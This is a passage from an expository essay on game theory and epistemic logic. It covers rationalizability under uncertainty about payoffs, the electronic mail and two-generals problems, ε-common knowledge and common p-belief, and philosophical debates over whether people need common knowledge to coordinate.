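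Dekel and colleagues defend the definition with a second model of the same situation. Each player now has a private clue, either red or blue. If the clues match, the coin shows heads with probability 2/3, and if they differ, it shows tails with probability 2/3. Neither clue alone changes the probability of heads, so it is still common knowledge that each player gives heads a probability of 1/2. If Ann's clue is red and she thinks that Bob calls heads when his clue is red and tails when it is blue, she expects him to be right with probability 2/3, so she accepts the bet.

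The two models give the players the same belief hierarchies about the coin. If we required Ann to treat Bob's action as independent of θ given his type, she could accept the bet only in the second model. Interim correlated rationalizability allows both of her choices in both models. Dekel and colleagues prove that the actions it allows a type always depend only on that type's belief hierarchy. The actions that survive the first round depend only on what the type believes about θ. Those that survive the second depend on what it believes about θ and about which actions survive the first round for others, which depends only on the others' first-order beliefs. In general, the actions that survive k rounds depend only on the first k orders of belief.

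They also prove that these are the actions consistent with common certainty of rationality.

### Making any rationalizable action the only one

In Rubinstein's game, playing safe spreads from the far end of the chain, but risky play can spread in the same way. Weinstein and Yildiz return to the game with payoff θ and suppose that θ is 2/5, so taking the risk is better if the other player takes it with probability above 3/5. They construct two e-mail games in which messages get lost half the time. At the far end, θ is −2/5 in one game, which makes playing safe dominant, and 6/5 in the other, which makes taking the risk dominant. A player who is waiting for a reply thinks with probability 2/3 that their last message got lost, which is enough for either action to spread. So even if "θ is 2/5" is mutual knowledge to the thousandth order, the players must play safe in one game and take the risk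 in the other.

Their main theorem extends this to all games with finitely many players and actions, under the *richness assumption* that every action is strictly dominant for some value of θ.

**Theorem.** Let t be a type from a finite model, and let a be any action rationalizable for t. Under the richness assumption, for every k there is a type whose first k orders of belief are as close as we like to those of t, and for which a is the only rationalizable action.

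Bonanno's game shows how the proof works. Ann's rationalizable strategies are A and B, and Bob's are e and f. In the following chain, each type is certain of facing the type in the row below.

| Type | What the type believes about payoffs | Only rationalizable strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Ann 4 | as in Bonanno's table | A |
| Bob 3 | as in Bonanno's table | e |
| Ann 2 | as in Bonanno's table | B |
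| Bob 1 | as in Bonanno's table | f |
| Ann 0 | A is strictly dominant | A |

Ann 0 must play A. Every other type has only one best reply to the strategy in the row below, so the choices follow the circle of best replies described earlier. If we start instead from a type for whom B is dominant, the same reasoning gives e, A, f and B. The two types at the top of these chains have the same first four orders of belief about payoffs, the ones they would have if Bonanno's table were common knowledge, but one must play A and the other B. With longer chains, their beliefs can match up to any finite order.

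The last type in this chain has a dominant action, which leaves every type along the chain with only one choice. In the similar chains for games with known payoffs, the last type could believe anything, so the chain showed only that a strategy was possible.

Ann's action may be a best reply only to a belief that gives positive probability to several combinations of θ and Bob's action. The proof then replaces each of Bob's actions with a type of Bob for whom that action is the only choice, and keeps the probabilities the same. The chain then branches, but each step uses the same reasoning.

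Ties require a further adjustment. For example, Bob's strategies f and g are both best replies to D. To break the tie in favor of g, we let his type assign a tiny probability to payoffs that make g dominant. The theorem therefore guarantees beliefs that are close to those of t rather than identical.

The types in the example have false beliefs, since Bob 3 is certain of facing Ann 2 when he is facing Ann 4. But false beliefs are not essential, because Weinstein and Yildiz prove that suitable types always exist in finite models with a common prior.

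A type's only choice can also be an action that is not rationalizable under common knowledge of the payoffs, but only if the type's beliefs match those under common knowledge for few enough orders. In Bonanno's game, a chain through h, D and g leads to a type of Ann who must play C, though her first three orders of belief are close to those under common knowledge. No type whose first four orders match exactly can play C, because the fourth round of elimination removes C and depends only on those four orders.

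This suggests that orders of knowledge of payoffs have much the same effect as orders of knowledge of rationality. *Finite-Order Implications of Any Equilibrium* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2004) makes this precise for games without ties, assuming that the players follow a fixed equilibrium in which every action occurs for some type. If the payoffs are mutual knowledge of order k, the possible actions are exactly those that would be possible if the payoffs were common knowledge and rationality were mutual knowledge of order k.

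### What a modeller can predict

Weinstein and Yildiz also show that when a type has only one rationalizable action, every type with sufficiently similar beliefs has the same one. A type with several rationalizable actions therefore lies on the boundary between regions. For each of those actions, there is a region arbitrarily close to the type where only that action is rationalizable.

Economists often choose among rationalizable strategies with a *refinement*, an additional criterion such as preferring the equilibrium that pays everyone more. At θ = 2/5 this criterion predicts that both players take the risk. But a modeller who knows the players' beliefs only up to some finite order, however high, cannot rule out the type for whom playing safe is the only rationalizable action, and for that type the refinement would have to predict safe play. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that a refinement's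 prediction survives small errors about beliefs only if it holds for all rationalizable strategies, in which case the refinement is unnecessary.

Infinitely long games pose a technical problem because players have uncountably many possible plans. In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz extend the theorem to such games if events in the distant future hardly affect payoffs, as when players discount future gains. For any plan that is rationalizable for a given type, and any number of moves L, some type with nearly the same low-order beliefs must follow that plan for the first L moves.

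This matters for repeated games, which often have many equilibria. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains in every round by defecting, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. Economists often focus on the equilibria in which patient players cooperate. By the theorem, some types with nearly the same beliefs as these players must defect for the first million rounds. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, show that any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what that player could secure alone can be the only rationalizable ones for some nearby types. This holds even if those types take it as common knowledge that the game is repeated with a particular discount factor.

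### What can stand at the end of the chain?

These results depend on which states the modeller allows at the far end of a chain. Under the richness assumption, every action is dominant in some state, so a chain can start from any action. Penta (2013) argues that this test is often unnecessarily demanding, because some facts about payoffs may be common knowledge. For example, a firm's rivals may be unsure of its costs while no one in the chain suspects that it would rather lose money.

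In *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge*, Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2021) assume that payoffs are common knowledge but that the players are uncertain whether one will see the other's move. In their example, Ann chooses the row, Bob chooses the column, and Ann's payoff is listed first.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

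If it is common knowledge that neither Ann nor Bob sees the other's choice, every strategy is rationalizable. If it is common knowledge that Bob sees Ann's choice, she plays U, he replies with L, and she gets her best result.

Suppose Bob can't see Ann's choice and both know this, but he thinks she thinks it is commonly believed that he can. He expects U and plays L. If Ann knows that he thinks this, she expects L and plays U. If Bob knows that she knows, he plays L again, and so on. Ann gets the first-mover advantage because, at some distant point in the chain, somebody thinks she has it.

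If the only possibility anyone considers is that Bob sees Ann's move, chains can start only from that possibility, and U and L are the only choices for almost all belief hierarchies, in the topological sense. If Ann might also see Bob's move, chains can also start from M and C. But no chain can start from D and R, so uncertainty about who sees whose move supports a refinement, whereas uncertainty about payoffs ruled one out.

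This may help to explain some experiments. When two people want to coordinate but prefer different equilibria, the one who chooses first tends to get their preferred equilibrium, even if the other does not see the choice. David Kreps reported that this happened over 70% of the time when he played such a game with students at Stanford, but he called his evidence casual. People might also favour the first mover because going first makes one equilibrium stand out.

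### Are the nearby types plausible?

Another objection concerns how likely the states at the far end of the chain are. In the two e-mail games that Weinstein and Yildiz construct, the players initially assign probability 1/2 to payoffs other than the actual ones. In 1997 Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris instead required the actual payoffs to have a high prior probability. Under this requirement, taking the risk can no longer spread to most states when θ is 2/5.

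Risky play spreads along a link in a single chain only if a player gives a probability of more than 3/5 to the state nearer the far end. With a common prior, that state must be more than one and a half times as likely as the next. The probabilities therefore shrink by more than a third at each link away from the far end, and all the states on the chain together have less than three times the probability of the far-end state. If the far-end state is very unlikely, so is every state to which risky play spreads.

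Safe play needs a probability of only 2/5, so the states can remain almost equally likely along the chain. In a version of the e-mail game in Oyama's *Email Game* (2023), the type with a dominant action has a prior probability of only ε, but the action still spreads to every other type because it is risk-dominant.

Weinstein and Yildiz reply that a common prior is often just a device for describing the players' present beliefs. If the players never actually shared these prior probabilities, the far-end state's prior probability doesn't matter. But they accept that a modeller with reliable prior probabilities can predict more. Suppose a modeller gives probability 1/3 to common knowledge that θ is 2/5 and 1/3 to each of the two e-mail games. In either e-mail game, ten or more messages go out only about once in a thousand times. So if the modeller learns that "θ is 2/5" is mutual knowledge of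 an order that would take at least ten messages, the probability of common knowledge rises to about 0.998.

One can also question whether types with similar low-order beliefs should count as close. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006), in *Topologies on types*, count two types as close only if they behave similarly in every game. By this standard, sending more messages never brings Ann and Bob close to common knowledge. Weinstein and Yildiz chose their standard to reflect what an outsider could find out about people's beliefs, and for that purpose it seems the better one. Their standard implies that a modeller cannot exclude the nearby types, but it gives no reason to expect them. In the Bonanno example, nothing about the situation explains why Ann would have the beliefs that force A rather than those that force B.

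The argument also assumes that players can reason along the whole chain and commonly believe that they can. *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2018) relaxes this assumption by letting players suspect, with arbitrarily small probability, that somebody can reason only to a finite depth. Some types then have several rationalizable actions, and so do all types close to them.

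## Can common knowledge be attained, and what can replace it?

The confirmations in the electronic mail game never give Ann and Bob common knowledge, because any message might get lost. Halpern and Moses prove that no unreliable communication can create common knowledge, and that small doubts about timing also prevent it, even when every message arrives. Taken literally, their results imply that people can hardly ever acquire common knowledge of anything new, although they seem to do so whenever someone makes an announcement.

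### Two generals

Two generals are camped on hills overlooking an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. If no message gets through, neither attacks. They want a plan under which neither ever attacks alone.

Under such a plan, the generals attack only if they have common knowledge that both are attacking. Suppose the first general attacks. In every state he cannot tell from the actual one, he has the same information, so he attacks there too, and the plan ensures the second general does the same. The first general therefore knows that both are attacking, and by the same reasoning so does the second. This makes their joint attack a public event, and a public event is common knowledge whenever it happens.

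But messages cannot give them this common knowledge. If some messages have arrived, the sender of the last one has heard nothing since, so he cannot distinguish the actual state from one in which that message was lost and everything before it was the same. Repeating this step gives a chain of states ending in one where no message has arrived and nobody attacks. So "both are attacking" is never common knowledge, and the generals never attack.

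The same chain shows that unreliable messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without them. Generals who share a clock can still have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. The result also holds if every message eventually arrives but may take any length of time.

The generals' problem comes from requiring that neither *ever* attacks alone. Halpern and Moses note that it is easy to find a plan under which, if one general attacks, the other very probably does too.

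### A delay of up to one second

Now suppose that every message arrives, either at once or exactly one second later. Alice sends Bob an undated message at noon, and it arrives at once. Both see the same clock, but Bob did not know in advance whether or when she would write. Two seconds after noon, the following chain leads to a state in which she has sent nothing. The table gives times in seconds after noon.

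| Link | Belongs to | Alice sends the message at | It arrives at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Bob | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Alice | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Bob | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Alice | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | Bob | not yet | not yet |

After the fifth link, the message is still on its way and Bob has heard nothing, so for all he knows, Alice has not written. Each passing second adds two links to the chain and one more "Alice knows that Bob knows". The number of levels of knowledge is always finite, so the fact that she sent the message never becomes common knowledge. Reducing the possible delay to a nanosecond would only make the levels accumulate faster.

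A delay does not by itself prevent common knowledge. If messages always took exactly one second, Alice's message would be common knowledge one second after noon. The same is true if the delay is uncertain but never longer than one second, and she writes the time in the message, because both of them know that a message dated noon must have arrived by then.

*Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) explains the difference by simultaneity. If something is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is. So when it first becomes common knowledge, everyone's information must change at the same moment. Dated messages make this possible, but undated ones do not.

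In practice, nobody can be certain of exact simultaneity. Suppose that at every moment, some agent cannot tell whether a second agent still has their current information or already has the information they will have a moment later. The first agent then cannot distinguish the current state from one in which the second has the later information, and the second cannot distinguish that state from the actual next moment. These two links connect each moment to the next, so nothing can become common knowledge unless it was from the start. *Common Knowledge, Regained* points out that this applies even to two people who look each other in the eye while shaking hands on a deal.

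In finite models, some finite order of mutual knowledge is enough for common knowledge, but even that order is unattainable. So the infinitely many orders in the definition don't explain why common knowledge is unattainable.

### Ignoring or allowing for small delays

One reply is that a model need not represent time so finely. In the muddy children puzzle, suppose each child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to take in what the father says. His statement then never becomes common knowledge. But the children still answer correctly if they follow the usual rule, under which a child who sees k muddy faces answers "no" to the first k questions and "yes" after that. Fagin and colleagues conclude that a model without the delays is good enough for this task. It would not be good enough if the children had to answer at exactly the same moment.

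This is a sensible test for when modellers can ignore delays, but it does not describe what the children actually know. Halpern and Moses describe that more directly by weakening common knowledge. They replace "everyone knows" in its fixed-point definition with "everyone comes to know within some interval of length ε that includes the present", which gives *ε-common knowledge*. Alice's message produces it with ε equal to one second.

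Common knowledge corresponds to simultaneous actions, and ε-common knowledge to actions at most ε apart in time. For example, if a messenger always arrives within an hour, the first general can attack when he sends the messenger and the second when the messenger arrives. *Eventual common knowledge* corresponds to actions that all eventually happen. Neither ε-common knowledge nor eventual common knowledge helps if messages can get lost for good, since no plan can then guarantee that if one general attacks, the other ever will.

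These notions also lack some properties of knowledge. If a fact changes during the interval, everyone may know it at one point in the interval and know its opposite at another, so both count as known in the new sense.

### Knowledge at different times

*Common Knowledge, Regained* redefines common knowledge in terms of what people know when particular events happen to them. In the example, Alice's event is sending the message and Bob's is receiving it. The content is common knowledge in the new sense if Alice knows it when she sends the message, knows that Bob will know it when he receives the message, knows that he will then know that she knew it when she sent the message, and so on.

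Links now connect whole histories instead of moments. Alice has a link between two histories if she cannot tell them apart when she sends the message, and Bob has one if he cannot tell them apart when he receives it. The sixth link in the table disappears because it depends on what Bob knows before the message arrives. New chains of any length lead only to histories in which Alice sends the message and Bob receives it.

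The new kind of common knowledge requires *co-occurrence*, which means that in every history, either all the chosen events happen or none does. They can happen far apart in time. A note sent by carrier pigeon can be common knowledge even if the flight takes between seven and eight hours, as long as the pigeon always arrives.

Some kinds of coordination are possible without common knowledge in the usual sense. Suppose two generals without accurate clocks want to attack at sundown, and each needs an hour to prepare. Around noon, one learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary, who always reaches the other after one to two hours. Common knowledge in the usual sense does not arise before sundown, but it is an equilibrium for the first general to prepare after sending the emissary and for the second to prepare when the emissary arrives.

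This seems the best answer to the timing problem, because it leaves out only the moments that do not affect what people do. But it does not solve the delivery problem, because sending and receiving no longer co-occur if a message can get lost, however rarely. We need probabilities to distinguish a very reliable message from an unreliable one.

### Common p-belief

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a probabilistic substitute for common knowledge in 1989. An agent *p-believes* an event if they assign it probability at least p. An event is *p-evident* if everyone p-believes it whenever it happens. An event E is *common p-belief* at ω if some p-evident event contains ω and everyone p-believes E throughout that event.

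Common p-belief also has a fixed-point form. If B^p E is the event that everyone p-believes E, then common p-belief of E is the greatest event X that satisfies

X = B^p E ∩ B^p X.

With "knows" in place of "p-believes", this becomes the earlier equation X = K^1(E ∩ X), because people who know two events also know that both happen. Probabilities below 1 do not combine in this way, since Ann can give probability p to each of two facts about Bob's beliefs but less than p to both being true. Checking each string of the form "Ann p-believes that Bob p-believes …" separately may therefore give a weaker condition. Lederman's survey *Common Knowledge* (2017) also notes that iterated and fixed-point definitions can differ when p is below 1.

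Suppose that in the rare game Ann sends Bob a single message, which arrives with probability 0.99, and Bob sends no confirmation. Let F be the event that the message arrives. When F occurs, Bob is certain of it and Ann gives it probability 0.99, so F is 0.99-evident. Both are also certain that the game is the rare one, so that fact is common 0.99-belief.

It is still not common knowledge, but both can take the risk in equilibrium. Ann's expected payoff from doing so is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94, compared with 0 from playing safe.

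### Approximate agreement

Monderer and Samet also showed that people with a common prior must nearly agree if their posteriors are common p-belief for a high p. The following version has a short proof.

**Theorem.** Suppose Ann and Bob have partitions and a common prior, and let p be positive. If it is common p-belief that Ann's posterior for H is a and Bob's is b, then a and b differ by at most 1 − p.

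Let F be the p-evident event from the definition. Ann is certain of her own posterior for H, so it must equal a throughout F. Let G be the union of all her cells that overlap F. Her posterior equals a in each of these cells, so the probability of H given G is also a. She p-believes F in each of them, so the probability of F given G is at least p.

Now write h for the probability of H given F. The probability that both F and H hold, given G, is at least ph, so a is at least ph. Applying the same argument to the event that H is false shows that 1 − a is at least p(1 − h). Together these give

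ph ≤ a ≤ ph + 1 − p.

The same bounds hold for b, so a and b lie in an interval of length 1 − p. If p is 0.99, the posteriors differ by at most one percentage point.

### Why confirmations make things worse

In the electronic mail game, by contrast, "the game is the rare one" is never common p-belief when p is at least one half. We can number the states 0, 1, 2, … by the total number of messages sent. If F is a p-evident event and both players p-believe throughout F that the game is the rare one, then F cannot contain state 0, because Ann knows in state 0 that the game is the ordinary one.

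Let k be the lowest state in F. One player cannot tell k from k − 1 and thinks k − 1 more likely. Since k − 1 is not in F, this player gives F a probability below one half, so F is not p-evident.

In an exchange with confirmations where each message gets lost with probability 0.01, the highest p for which the players can have common p-belief is 0.99/1.99, or about 0.4975. They reach this level once two messages have been sent, and further messages do not raise it. A single message without confirmations would give them common 0.99-belief.

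The players fail to coordinate because the rare game is never common 2/3-belief. Suppose Ann plays safe in the ordinary game, and let F now be the event that both players take the risk. A player takes the risk only if they assign probability at least 2/3 to the other taking it too. Each player also knows their own choice, so F is 2/3-evident. F can happen only in the rare game, so the rare game would be common 2/3-belief whenever F happened. Since the rare game is never common 2/3-belief, the players never both take the risk.

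People sometimes compare common knowledge to a frictionless plane, an idealization that simplifies a model but hardly changes its predictions. The comparison fails if we treat common knowledge as the limit of higher and higher orders of mutual knowledge, since even a thousand orders bring Ann and Bob no closer to coordinating. It works better if we treat common knowledge as the limit of common p-belief as p approaches 1.

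### A boat in plain view

Lederman's dissertation, *Uncommon Knowledge*, argues that common knowledge can fail even when two people look at the same object. His example used a tree, which he later changed to a sailboat. *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (Bozdag and Roy, 2025) discusses the later version. Roman and Columba, two ideal reasoners on a game show, see each other's faces and a boat whose mast is 300 cm tall. If the mast is taller than 100 cm and both press a button, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone, or presses when the mast is 100 cm or shorter, loses $100.

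The boat is in plain view and it seems obvious that they should press, yet they may lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Suppose that each knows exactly how tall the mast looks to them but cannot rule out that it looks 1 cm shorter to the other. If it looks 300 cm tall to one, then for all they know it looks 299 cm tall to the other, who in that case could not rule out that it looks 298 cm tall to the first, and so on, as with Ann's and Bob's displays in the dial example. After 200 links, the mast looks only 100 cm tall, and the person seeing it does not know that it is taller than that, so the two do not have common knowledge that it is.

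This chain would stop only if people's judgments suddenly became perfectly precise just above some height. *Uncommon Knowledge* rejects this as absurd. It also points out that the argument does not deny positive introspection, the principle that people always know what they know, so accepting that principle is not a reason to dismiss the argument.

Common p-belief fails here too if p is above one half. Suppose that all heights within a wide range are equally likely and that errors are symmetric. Any p-evident event throughout which the contestants believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm has a lowest height at which the mast appears to either of them. A contestant who sees the mast at that height thinks it is as likely to look shorter to the other contestant as taller. If it does look shorter to the other, the event has not happened, so the first contestant gives the event a probability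 of at most one half, and p can be no higher than that.

But the contestants do not need a p above 1/2, because pressing is worthwhile if the other presses with a probability of at least 1/11. The event that the mast looks taller than 200 cm to both of them is 1/2-evident, and while it holds, both are certain that the mast is taller than 100 cm. They therefore have common 1/2-belief that it is tall enough. In the electronic mail game, a similar limit of about one half prevents coordination only because taking the risk requires a probability of at least 2/3.

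### Do people need common knowledge to coordinate?

Lederman draws a stronger conclusion, that common knowledge is not needed to explain how people behave. He imagines an angel telling each general, separately and truthfully, that the other will attack. Each then has good reason to attack, even if he has no idea what the other knows, because his decision depends on what he believes the other will do.

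The proof that the generals need common knowledge assumes that at every state of the model, a general attacks only if he believes that the other will. Whatever holds at every state is common knowledge, so the proof assumes that this rule is common knowledge. Lederman constructs a model in which a general breaks the rule only at a distant state, and the generals can then attack with just a few orders of mutual belief that both are attacking.

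He also finds it absurd that generals who have exchanged seventeen messages would still refuse to attack. In his account, a general estimates from experience how likely the other is to attack after that many messages. If success is worth M and attacking alone loses L, the general attacks once this probability exceeds L/(L + M). A more sophisticated general may think a step or two further about the other's reasoning, as in the level-k model.

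This fits the experiments on the electronic mail game that Lederman cites. People coordinate in it, though less often than when they can communicate openly. He suggests that they treat the game like ordinary correspondence, in which a few messages are enough. That seems plausible, but the account takes people's expectations as given. Its only explanation for why an open announcement should give people more reliable expectations than private messages is that they have more experience of announcements.

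Daniel Greco used this difference to argue for common knowledge. A teacher offers each of her students $10 if they all write down the same US state, other than the one they are in. If she announces that she grew up in Maine, they will probably all write "Maine". If she instead whispers this to each student and says she is telling nobody else, they probably will not. She could also whisper to each student that she is telling everyone, but that nobody else knows she is doing so. More complicated whispers can give the students mutual knowledge of any finite order, but none seems to make the fact as public as an announcement does.

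Lederman's survey suggests that the whispers may fail because they are confusing. The students might misunderstand them, or doubt that the others have understood. In experiments the survey cites, people did no better than chance at remembering reports with six nested attitudes, such as "he thinks that she believes that …". If confusion is the reason, students who hear an announcement recognise a familiar kind of public event and expect everyone to respond in the usual way, without working through many levels of knowledge.

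### Reasons to believe

Lewis's original account of common knowledge begins with such an event. It concerns what people have reason to believe, whether or not they form all the beliefs. Bozdag and Roy use Cubitt and Sugden's reconstruction, in which B is *Lewisian common knowledge* if some state of affairs A, the basis, meets four conditions:

- If A holds, everyone has reason to believe that it does.
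- Anyone with reason to believe A has reason to believe that everyone else does too.
- Anyone with reason to believe A has reason to believe B.
- People share standards of reasoning. If A gives Ann reason to believe something, she can expect it to give Bob reason to believe the same thing.

Suppose A is the teacher's announcement and B is the fact that she grew up in Maine. By the first and third conditions, each student has reason to believe B. By the second, each has reason to believe that the others have reason to believe A. Because the students share standards, A also gives each of them reason to believe that the others have reason to believe B. Applying the fourth condition to this conclusion gives the next level, and so on.

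Bozdag and Roy argue that the height of the mast can be public in this sense even though it is not common knowledge. The chain from 300 cm down to 100 cm is made up of heights that Roman and Columba cannot rule out, but failing to rule out a height is not a reason to believe it is the right one. If the mast were 299 cm tall, Columba would have reason to believe it was between 298 and 300 cm. But Roman has no reason to believe it is 299 cm tall, so he has no reason to think she is in that position. They can therefore have reason to believe at every level that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

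Bozdag and Roy simply assume that Roman and Columba's shared view of the stage provides a suitable basis. Their defence also depends on what counts as a reason. If having reason to believe something meant giving it a probability of at least 60%, the first condition would make the basis 0.6-evident. The argument about common p-belief shows that no such basis exists for the height of the mast when heights are evenly spread and errors are symmetric. Their formal model avoids this because it ranks states by plausibility instead of assigning them probabilities. Such a ranking may capture what people mean when they call a fact public, but players deciding whether to take a risk also need to know how strong their reasons are.
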